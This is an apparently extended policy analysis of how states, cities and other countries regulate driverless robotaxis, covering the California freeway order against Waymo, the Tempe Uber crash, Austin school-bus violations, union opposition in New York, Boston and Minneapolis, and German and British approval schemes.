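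The April rules made the order easier to issue. They let the DMV restrict a permit by area, type of road, weather or time of day, or require a person in the car. Normally the DMV must give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can request a hearing before the DMV's director or the director's appointee, but the order takes effect in the meantime. In 2023 the department asked Cruise to cut its fleet and later suspended it altogether. Officials will probably be more willing to bar a company from one type of road than to end a service that was already providing over a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles in late 2025.

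To get back onto the freeways, Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem. It has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations that they are supposed to handle. The DMV will review the evidence and decide. It has set no date, and the restriction stays in place if the department finds that deficiencies remain. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, much as it was when Waymo first applied for a permit. (A federal law along the lines of H.R. 7390 might limit such orders.)

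Cities had no formal part in the freeway ban, since the Highway Patrol is a state force and the freeways belong to the state. The ban did not affect Waymo's service on city streets, which was the subject of Lurie's complaints. It may have covered only freeways because of speed, since a mistake on a freeway is more likely to kill someone than a stall outside a fireworks display. But cities still have the same grievance as before. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials in San Diego responded to the ban by asking for more control, also citing an incident at a trolley station.

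### Why Waymo also stopped in Phoenix, Miami and Austin

The order binds Waymo only in California. The company still paused public freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said it did so under its "safety-first principles", to evaluate its performance.

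This is most likely because Waymo's cars run much the same software everywhere. If one fails to recognise a closed lane in Burlingame, that is evidence that its cars in Phoenix could fail in the same way. A finding against one Waymo car therefore applies to a large part of the fleet, whereas a human driver losing a licence in California is no evidence about other drivers in Arizona.

Lawyers would have given the same advice. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker in Miami the following week, the family's lawyer would have shown the jury California's finding and asked why the company had kept driving. Federal regulators, who had already received one recall report on the problem, could have asked the same question. These pressures apply even in states that would never have issued such an order.

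Political scientists call the spread of California's strict rules to other places the "California effect", with car emissions as the standard example. Carmakers often built to California's limits nationally because making two versions of a car was expensive. That reason hardly applies to Waymo, which can switch off freeway driving in one state and leave it on in another. California's influence elsewhere in November came mainly from information about a defect, together with the legal risk of ignoring it.

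It is unclear how much of the pause was due to the order. Waymo had paused freeway rides nationally in May after the first construction-zone incidents, so it might have done so again without the order. But Potter places the wider pause days after the DMV's finding, and Cruise also stopped nationwide two days after its suspension in 2023. Twice, a company has withdrawn a service across the country after the DMV restricted it in California.

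A resident of Phoenix could object that an agency answerable to Californians had, in effect, taken away a service in Arizona. Supporters of national rules complain about this kind of spillover, though here people outside California may have gained some safety as well as lost some convenience. The effect outside California is also less likely to last than that of a national rule, because Waymo can resume freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without the DMV approval it needs in California.

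## Texas and Arizona: states that opened the roads and shut cities out

California requires companies to apply for permission before their cars can drive themselves. Texas and Arizona instead started by allowing driverless cars on the roads like any other car unless a law forbade it. Both did so before robotaxis were a real business, and neither let cities refuse.

### Lawful unless forbidden

The Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 2205, *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, in May 2017, in the same session in which it overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules. The act has two main provisions. One lets a car drive itself "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present in the vehicle". The other bars state agencies and political subdivisions, which include cities, counties and school districts, from imposing "a franchise or other regulation related to the operation of"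 such a car.

The car had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, meet federal standards, and be registered and insured. The law did not assign anyone to check that the car could obey traffic law before it went on the road. If the car broke a traffic law, the owner of the driving system counted as its operator.

HB 100 had moved the power to permit or stop ride-hailing from cities to a state department. SB 2205 left no one in Texas with either power over driverless cars. If the cars turned out to be dangerous, the state would have to wait for federal regulators or for the next session of its own legislature.

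This caused little controversy. General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill and nobody testified against it, according to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), an analysis written for Texas legislators. Some opponents thought even this much law might hold the technology back. Others wanted higher insurance limits, in case a small firm that retrofitted cars could not pay for damage those cars caused. The bill passed 31-0 in the Senate and 137-1 in the House.

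In August 2015 Arizona Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order telling state agencies to take "any necessary steps" to help companies test and run self-driving cars on public roads (quoted in Tiffany & Bosco, *The Road Ahead*). The only condition on the driving was that somebody, in the car or elsewhere, could direct the car's movement if necessary. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a permit. The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that "there are no special permits or licensing required".

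Ducey's second order, on March 1, 2018, asked slightly more of companies whose cars had nobody inside. They had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, were registered and insured, and could reach a safe stop if the system failed. Companies with a person in each car did not have to file a statement. The state had no process for verifying the statements. The order also provided for suspending companies that broke the law, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

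Arizona's orders left cities out of the process without banning city rules as Texas had, because a governor's order directs state agencies. In 2021 the legislature put much of the 2018 order into statute by votes of 59-0 and 26-1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, seventeen days after the second order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, next to Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, spent 20 months on the case. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

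The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "other" and bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber also had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

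The software detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one so it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, although their checks over eleven months caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

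The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for several contributing failures. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Uber had never sent the state an application or a safety statement, because its cars always had somebody inside.

Uber stopped testing in every city the next day. Ducey had the transport department suspend Uber's tests on March 26. They had already stopped, but the suspension prevented Uber from resuming in Arizona when it chose. In December Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car. Arizona did not change its rules for other companies. In November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that another company could still test there just as Uber had, and recommended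 that the state require companies to apply for permission to test and have experts review the applications.

Tempe would have had little chance of finding the software errors by reading Uber's documents. Uber had missed them after about 50,000 trips along the route, during which its operators regularly met people crossing mid-block. A physical test might have caught the fault if the city had thought to drive the car at a dummy pushing a bicycle. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, later did this with an ordinary Volvo of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

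Local knowledge of the site would not have helped much either. A brick pattern in the median looked like a footpath, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. But ten years of records from before the crash showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch, so an official had no obvious reason to warn Uber.

A simple staffing rule had the best chance of preventing the Tempe crash. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which its officials wrote with Tempe in mind, asks for a second person in any test car going faster than 25 mph, or extra training for a lone operator. Either a city council or the state could have written such a rule without understanding any software. Strictness alone would not have been enough, because California's much longer list of testing conditions, as the NTSB describes it, did not include a second person.

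### Austin's school buses, 2025 to 2026

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights to load or unload children. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus as students were getting off. Waymo said the bus had blocked a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Federal regulators learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rated the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents as high.

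Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses several times in Austin. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who do this, and the Atlanta case led the district's police to search the recordings for Waymo cars. They found violations going back to the first week of classes in August. An assistant police chief said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the bus drivers had reported one.

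On November 5 Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. On November 20 the district's lawyer replied that there had now been 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, including five since Waymo's letter. In one of them, the district wrote, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). The district's police chief said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo had updated its software again on November 17 and believed that its cars now did better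 around school buses than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

The district's letter reached federal regulators, who had more power than the district. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused as requested and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall in early December and filed it on December 10. The recall was a software update covering 3,067 vehicles, which stayed in service.

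The violations continued into January. On the 12th, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street, and its system sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Something similar happened two days later with a bus on a special-needs route. By January 23, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, the district had documented 23 incidents, and it asked again for a pause during school hours, Education Week (2026) reported. The count later reached 24. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

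Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts illegal passes by all drivers in the district at a little over 7,000 a year, so Waymo's 1.5 a week would be less than 1% of the total. We can't tell whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at stopping without knowing Waymo's share of the traffic around Austin's buses.

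The district still had a good reason to treat Waymo differently. Its camera programme mails citations to car owners, and annual violations fell from at least 10,000 after it began. The district's transport director attributed the drop to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo was a repeat offender whose cars all ran similar software, and two announced fixes had not stopped the violations.

The district could detect the fault, fine the company and complain, but it could not stop the cars. SB 2205 barred it, as a political subdivision, from even limiting their hours. The district wanted Waymo to pause service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours, which is a lot to ask over a fault that had injured nobody. A regulator could have tried something less restrictive, such as keeping the cars off particular streets while buses were loading there. The district had the timetables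 to design such a rule but no authority to impose it, and in the autumn of 2025 no Texas agency could impose it either.

### Texas adds a state permit

The Texas Legislature had already started to fill that gap in 2025 with *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods without a human driver. The House vote, 96-42, was much closer than in 2017. The requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, after the state had written its rules.

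The authorisation is easy to get. The company acknowledges in writing that its cars meet roughly the same conditions as those in the 2017 law and can reach a safe stop if the system fails. It also certifies that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

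Suspending an authorisation for dangerous driving is harder:

1. The department must find that a car is not in safe operational condition and that running it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to.
2. It sends the company its evidence and allows a "reasonable period" to fix the problem.
3. If the company certifies within that period that it has fixed the problem, and explains how, the process ends there.
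4. If the company does not, the department decides on a suspension or restriction. The company has 10 days to ask for a review and the department 10 days to finish it, and only then does the decision take effect.
5. The company may then demand a hearing. If the state does not hold it within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation comes back automatically.

The department may suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but it may not suspend one immediately for endangering the public. California's DMV can act immediately when it finds an imminent hazard.

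This procedure might not have achieved much in the case of Austin's buses. Waymo would have disputed that passing a bus was likely to cause serious injury, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles warns in its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* that it is unlikely to act on anything less. If the department had acted, Waymo could have certified its November update as the correction. But the department could have threatened the school-hours restriction that the district wanted, and a company that has to sign a certificate for the state has more reason to check that its fix works.

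SB 2807 kept the ban on city rules and in effect added a second, because it classes robotaxi services as ride-hailing companies, which HB 100 already protects from city rules. Local police can still enforce traffic law against the cars, and the company now receives the ticket. Anyone, including a city official, can file a complaint on the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles website, a channel the department opened with *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

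### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, about five weeks before the new permits became mandatory, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and drove into it. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, WDBO reported.

Waymo filed a recall on April 30, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects water that may be too deep to cross, according to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that in mid-May Waymo had made interim changes but was still developing a permanent remedy.

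San Antonio could have closed the road to all traffic, because SB 2205 did not change ordinary traffic powers. But the city could not have ordered Waymo alone to stay off flood-prone roads when heavy rain was forecast, even though a city's road crews are likely to know which roads flood.

### Fast to deploy, slower to correct

The permissive model brought driverless cars onto the roads sooner. By March 2018, about 600 autonomous cars were driving in Arizona, and Waymo was running some with nobody at the wheel, according to a news report reposted by Rose Law Group. In November 2019, Waymo was still the only company with a California permit to test without a driver, and it had not yet started. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, as supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argue from the data, an earlier start is a safety benefit that a fair judgment of Texas and Arizona has to count.

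Their record on finding and fixing faults is more mixed.

| Fault | How it came to light | Time to first halt or recall | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software and lone, unsupervised operator, Tempe | A death | One day (Uber's own halt); eight days (state suspension) | Arizona kept its rules |
| Waymo cars passing school buses, Austin | A media report from Atlanta, then the district's cameras | Almost four months from the first violations | More violations after the recall |
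| Waymo cars entering floodwater, San Antonio | The loss of a car | Ten days | Permanent remedy still unfinished in mid-May |

No state regulator found any of the three. In Austin, the evidence existed only because the school district had bought cameras to catch human drivers, and a district without them might never have known. Cities also vary in what they collect. Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents involving autonomous vehicles, but Houston said it had none, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

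After a death in Tempe and a car in a creek, each company acted within days because neither could deny that something was wrong. In Austin, Waymo thought the risk was smaller than the district did, and it kept driving while the two sides argued. A permissive state can therefore get quick corrections when the company agrees that there is a problem. When the company disagrees, someone else needs the power to overrule it, and Texas gave no one that power until May 2026.

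## Boston, New York and Minneapolis: places that can still say no

Waymo has to persuade the legislatures of New York and Massachusetts to allow driverless cars, whereas in Texas it is opponents who need the legislature to act, by banning them. Minnesota law is unclear, so each side is trying to settle the question first. As of late 2026, no company was offering driverless rides in New York City, Boston or Minneapolis.

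The legal default, the rule that applies when nobody acts, determines which side needs a new law. That side is at a serious disadvantage, because a state bill normally has to get through committees, two chambers and the governor's office, and opponents can block it at any one of these stages.

New York has the clearest default of the three. State law requires an operator in the car, ready to take control, whenever a company tests an autonomous vehicle, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. The company needs a permit from the state's motor-vehicle department and, in New York City, another from the city's transport department. New York City can therefore approve or refuse testing, a power San Francisco has never had.

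Massachusetts has no law authorising driverless service. Waymo (2026) wrote in February that the state would have to legalise fully autonomous vehicles before the company could offer rides in Boston. Minnesota has no rules specific to autonomous vehicles either, but MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) describes the company's position there as a legal grey area. Minnesota's traffic laws generally assume a driver who can take responsibility after a crash or when the police pull the car over.

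Uber would probably have launched in both states and argued about the law later. Waymo has not done this, perhaps because police can easily recognise an empty robotaxi and tow it, whereas an Uber looked like any other private car.

### New York: a withdrawn plan and a lapsed pilot

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Companies would have had to meet safety standards and secure local support, according to OECD's *New York Proposes Legislation to Allow Limited Robotaxi Deployment* (2026). Towns could have opted into pilots on terms set by the state, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). Each town could therefore have decided whether to allow a pilot.

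Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19, before legislators had voted on it. Her spokesperson said that after conversations with legislators and others "it was clear that the support was not there" (Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026)). Neither chamber had published its response to her budget. Karines Reyes, an Assembly member who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis, said that she and her colleagues had not met to discuss the plan.

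The opponents included labour unions, street-safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports. Ten years earlier, established drivers had wanted to keep Uber itself out. The chair of the state Senate's transport committee, some disability advocates and an upstate business group regretted the withdrawal. The business group argued that robotaxis could serve areas with little public transport.

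In August 2025, under Mayor Eric Adams, New York City let Waymo test a fleet that grew to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a specialist behind each wheel. The city permit expired on March 31, 2026, under Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani. Waymo had reported no collisions, and its state permit expired at the same time, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. The Transport Workers Union, which had called for an end to the tests, reported that the city had declined to renew the city permit. Waymo also needed a new state permit to continue testing.

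The Road to Autonomy's *The Moon Before Manhattan* quotes a spokesperson for the city's transport department as saying that its top priority was public safety and that policy "will center workers and their well-being". Eight cars with people at the wheel threatened hardly any jobs, so if workers' interests did influence the decision, the concern must have been about what the tests would lead to.

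Waymo now has to campaign for a law in New York State. Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that in September the company was funding A Better Road Forward, a group whose advisers include a former city council speaker and a former head of the state's motor-vehicle department. At the time, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

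A company can overcome an unfavourable default, but it may have to spend heavily. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million on state lobbying in the first half of 2026. Uber and a group it backed spent almost $14 million, mainly to change car-insurance law, and won two of the three changes they wanted. The two campaigns differed in too many ways to show that money decided either outcome.

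### Boston: an ordinance the city has not needed

On July 24, 2025, Boston's city council questioned Waymo for four hours about the mapping and testing it had done there that summer. The next day council member Erin Murphy announced a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle.

As it stood in October, the proposal would have barred self-driving cars from Boston until the city had finished a study and set up a permit system. Even then, each car would have needed a person inside who could intervene. Claims Journal's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* reports that the sponsors came from both the progressive and moderate wings of the council. A Waymo spokesperson said Boston would be the first major city to ban the technology "based entirely on vibes". Gabriela Coletta Zapata, who chaired the committee reviewing the proposal, said it needed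 more work before a vote.

The council does not appear to have voted on the proposal since, and has had little need to, because the state has not allowed driverless service. In the spring of 2026 Governor Maura Healey's administration considered authorising it in an economic development bill. Her economic development secretary, Eric Paley, discussed the idea with labour leaders in April and May. They rejected it, fearing that driverless vehicles would eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. The administration left the measure out of the bill and neither chamber added it, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026).

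The public did not learn how the idea had been dropped until the Boston Globe reported it on November 30. In *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, Wilkins (2026) gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer on transport policy, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

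If Massachusetts legalises driverless cars, Boston's proposal will matter again unless the new law bars cities from regulating them. The company would presumably ask for such a ban.

### Minneapolis: seven votes of the nine it needed

Waymo has been testing its self-driving cars in Minneapolis, with people behind the wheel, since the winter of 2025–26. In the spring of 2026, both parties in the Minnesota legislature agreed that the state needed its own rules, but they disagreed about the cars' safety and economic effects and passed nothing. Cities had to decide what to do without knowing whether they had legal authority to act, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

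The Minneapolis council approved an ordinance on October 1. Starting in October 2027, it required every driverless ride-hailing car to carry a human monitor who held a driver's licence and earned at least the minimum wage. Council member Robin Wonsley described it as basic protection while the city worked out fuller rules, but Waymo called it a de facto ban.

Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. In an interview the day after the vote, he said it "doesn't make sense" (Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). His office had already called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to preempt the city. Frey wanted the state to take the lead, with regulation aimed at safety.

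On October 15 the council voted 7-5 to override him (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), two votes short of the nine it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). The sponsors said they would try again.

Frey had good reason to expect preemption, since the legislature had overridden the city's ride-hailing rules in 2024. But that dispute also led to a statewide minimum pay rate for drivers, so supporters of the monitor rule could reasonably hope that provoking the state would work again.

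St. Paul, the neighbouring capital, chose to study the question first. On October 14 its council told the planning commission to consult drivers, disability advocates and others, then suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. Council president Rebecca Noecker said that human monitors might be the answer but that it was too early to say (MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push* (2026)). She thought the city had "breathing room" because no company was about to launch there. A study carries little risk under those conditions, but it would be riskier in Minneapolis, where the law may not stop Waymo from starting a service before the study is finished.

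### Which fights the unions win

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, have campaigned across the country against driverless vehicles. In 2026 they helped defeat bills that would have allowed the vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. Missouri has a Republican government, so this opposition can succeed outside Democratic states.

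Unions and drivers' groups have done much worse when they were the ones who needed a new law. *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* (Lee, 2025) covers the older cases below, and *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports the Illinois result.

| What unions and drivers' groups wanted | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To stop a measure allowing driverless vehicles | New York, 2026 | Governor withdrew it |
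| | Massachusetts, 2026 | Administration dropped it |
| | Six other states, 2026 | Bills failed |
| | Illinois, 2026 | Pilot bill had stalled by November |
| To pass a ban or a human-on-board rule | California, heavy vehicles, 2023 and 2024 | Governor vetoed both bills |
| | Colorado, large trucks, 2025 | Governor vetoed it |
| | Washington, all autonomous vehicles, 2025 | Bill died in committee |
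| | Boston, 2025 | Apparently no vote |
| | Minneapolis, 2026 | Mayor vetoed it |

The attitudes of governors and mayors do not explain this pattern. Hochul and Healey were open to robotaxis, as were Gavin Newsom in California and Jared Polis in Colorado. But Newsom and Polis were defending a default that suited the industry, and could do so with a veto. Hochul and Healey had to get a legislature to act. (Arizona's governor had opened the roads by executive order, but a New York governor cannot use an order to waive a statute that requires an operator.)

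A veto is also less durable than a default. Newsom and Polis both leave office in January 2027, and their successors may sign what they refused to. In New York and Massachusetts, the default favors opponents until a majority forms to change it.

*Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that a District of Columbia bill to allow robotaxis but cap their fleets stalled in committee in mid-November amid arguments over jobs and safety. A bill that would let robotaxi companies operate can fail even when it places substantial limits on them.

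### Jobs, safety and the human monitor

Most of the council members who want restrictions openly say they are concerned about jobs. Enrique Pepén of Boston said his main worry was the loss of jobs and livelihoods. In Minneapolis, Wonsley argued that automation has a record of displacing workers and that technological progress should not come at their expense.

Drivers have a serious case. Many have invested their whole lives in the work, according to Said Mohamed, who drives for both Uber and Lyft in Minneapolis. If robotaxis replaced them, they would bear the loss personally, while the benefits of cheaper or more reliable rides would be spread thinly over everyone else. Immigrants make up more than half of Minnesota's ride-hailing drivers. Hwa Jeong Kim, a St. Paul council member, cited an estimate that the state's drivers generate $561 million in economic output and $43 million in state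 and local taxes. Minnesota would lose less than that, since passengers who saved money on rides would spend some of it on other things. But Jamal Osman of Minneapolis was right that drivers' pay circulates locally, while most of a robotaxi company's revenue does not.

Drivers have the most bargaining power before a robotaxi service opens. Murphy wanted protections for workers in place "before anything happens that we can't turn back from". Uber's history supports her, because once the company had enough riders, politicians found it very hard to take the service away.

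The unions also make a safety argument. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, cited Waymo's failures around emergency crews and school buses and during San Francisco's power cut, and expected much worse in New York's traffic. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) also defends the city's caution.

The details of the proposed rules, however, fit job protection better than safety. Boston's ordinance required a study of the effect on ride-hailing drivers' employment, not of crashes. Minneapolis set a minimum wage for monitors but would have let companies run without them until October 2027, a delay that is hard to explain if the concern is safety. A Teamsters representative told Washington's legislature that every autonomous vehicle should keep a human operator "regardless of the automation level", which would apply even to vehicles with an excellent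 safety record.

A monitor might still prevent some crashes, but the operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash was watching a television show. People are bad at supervising a system that almost never requires intervention, and they probably get worse at it as the system improves. A city that wanted safety from monitors would have to regulate their training, shifts and phone use, which a licence and a minimum wage do not do.

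The safety complaints may still be valid, and an elected council is entitled to protect its residents' jobs. A levy on each ride to compensate displaced drivers, for instance, would cost less than paying someone to sit in every car. Mixed motives also carry a legal risk. If a federal robotaxi law let cities keep only their safety rules, a company's lawyers would quote in court the council members' speeches about jobs, as evidence that a rule was not about safety.

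### The case for taking the decision away from cities

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, thinks compromise with these opponents is impossible because they want to prevent deployment, not make it safer. His best example is from San Francisco, where Waymo asked in 2023 for permission to build a 44-space car park on land it owned. A retired Teamster appealed, worried that Waymo might later use the site for robot deliveries. Waymo said the spaces were for employees and that it had no plans for a delivery service there. The city's supervisors had almost no power over the robotaxis themselves, so they used their power over land and unanimously rejected the car park.

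Lee also argues that bans are more likely to lead to deaths than to prevent them. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 80% fewer serious crashes than comparable human-driven ones over their first 70 million miles, and the traffic-safety experts Lee consulted found the company's research credible. He expects robotaxis to become ubiquitous in Republican states and rare in Democratic ones unless Democratic leaders stand up to the Teamsters. He sees California as a model because the state government has authority over robotaxis and Newsom's administration supported them.

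Andrew Miller, who republished the article in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*, drew a blunter conclusion: "We CANNOT permit driverless technology to be regulated by city-level entities." He thinks states or Canadian provinces should decide, or the federal government if states resist.

Events since then suggest that cities are not the main obstacle. Lee said he would not be surprised if Boston passed its ordinance, but the council has apparently not voted. Minneapolis passed one, but the mayor stopped it. The refusals that held came from state governments, the level at which Miller wanted the decision made. Taking all power over robotaxis away from Boston and New York City would not have brought driverless taxis to their streets in 2026.

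Miller's fallback of federal preemption would solve that problem, but it weakens his principle. If he supports state control only until a state refuses, he is choosing whichever level will approve. The unions do the same, with the opposite aim, when they ask a city for a rule the state has not passed.

A better reason for moving the decision to a higher level of government is that a city council is poorly equipped to judge driving software. That is an argument against letting cities set the software's safety standard, but it does not settle whether a town should have to accept the service. Under Hochul's plan, the state would have set the safety terms and each town would have decided whether to allow robotaxis. A town could have refused them to protect its drivers' jobs, without having to claim that the cars were dangerous.

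## Germany and Britain: national approval of the vehicle, local approval of the service

Germany and Britain have both enacted laws similar to Governor Hochul's abandoned plan for New York. A national agency decides whether a car can drive itself safely, and another body has to agree before the car carries passengers in a particular place. Dividing approval between the vehicle and the place should be more durable than the American division between the vehicle and the driver, because a national test of a car doesn't determine whether a town has room for it.

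### Germany: the car and the operating area

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let cars run without a driver inside defined areas. A 2022 ordinance, lexmea's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, contains the procedure. It has three steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit for the vehicle.
2. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company running the service, applies for approval of a defined operating area. The authority that decides is whichever one the state's own law designates.
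3. The keeper registers the vehicle, as with any other car.

The federal authority examines the technology and refuses a permit unless the car meets every requirement. The car must handle the whole driving task in its operating area without a human intervening, obey traffic law, and stop safely on its own when it cannot continue. If it cannot avoid a crash, it must put human life above property, and it may not rank people by personal characteristics such as age. A human supervisor must be able to switch it off remotely.

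The state authority does not repeat that work. It considers whether the proposed roads suit what the car can do, and whether running it there would endanger people or disrupt traffic. It could turn down a route with tram crossings that the car cannot manage, for example. Protecting taxi drivers' jobs is not part of this test. (A company that charges passengers also needs a licence under Germany's passenger-transport law, which does let officials consider the local taxi trade.)

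"Local" is slightly misleading for Germany, because the states control who approves the service. Each of the sixteen states chooses its own authority, which may be a ministry or a state agency. An ordinary city has no veto unless its state gives it one. Hamburg's government decides for itself because Hamburg is both a city and a state.

The ordinance provides separately for suspending or revoking the vehicle's permit and the approval of the area. A state can therefore end a service that works badly on its roads while the same car keeps running elsewhere. The federal authority can withdraw a defective car from the whole country. A state authority with the power to end a local service would have helped Austin's school district in the autumn of 2025.

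The law has led to few driverless services so far. An early approval, in 2022, covered a Bosch and Mercedes-Benz system that parks cars in a garage at Stuttgart airport. Through 2025, the best-known passenger trials on public roads, including Volkswagen's in Hamburg, had safety drivers. Refusals are hard to count because sixteen states run their own approvals.

### Britain: a permit that needs local consent

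Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, British ministers will authorise vehicles that pass a self-driving test, but that part of the law is not due to take full effect until the second half of 2027. Until then, the Vehicle Certification Agency, a national body, assesses whether a car can drive itself, and the government uses an older law to list the cars that can. A listing may cover only certain streets or exclude conditions such as snow.

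Part 5 of the Act, on passenger services, took effect early, on May 15, 2026. It creates a permit that exempts a company from taxi, minicab and bus licensing law, which assumes a human driver. In England the transport secretary grants the permit through the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already polices lorries and buses. Each permit specifies the area, the vehicles, how long it lasts and any conditions. A permit can last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

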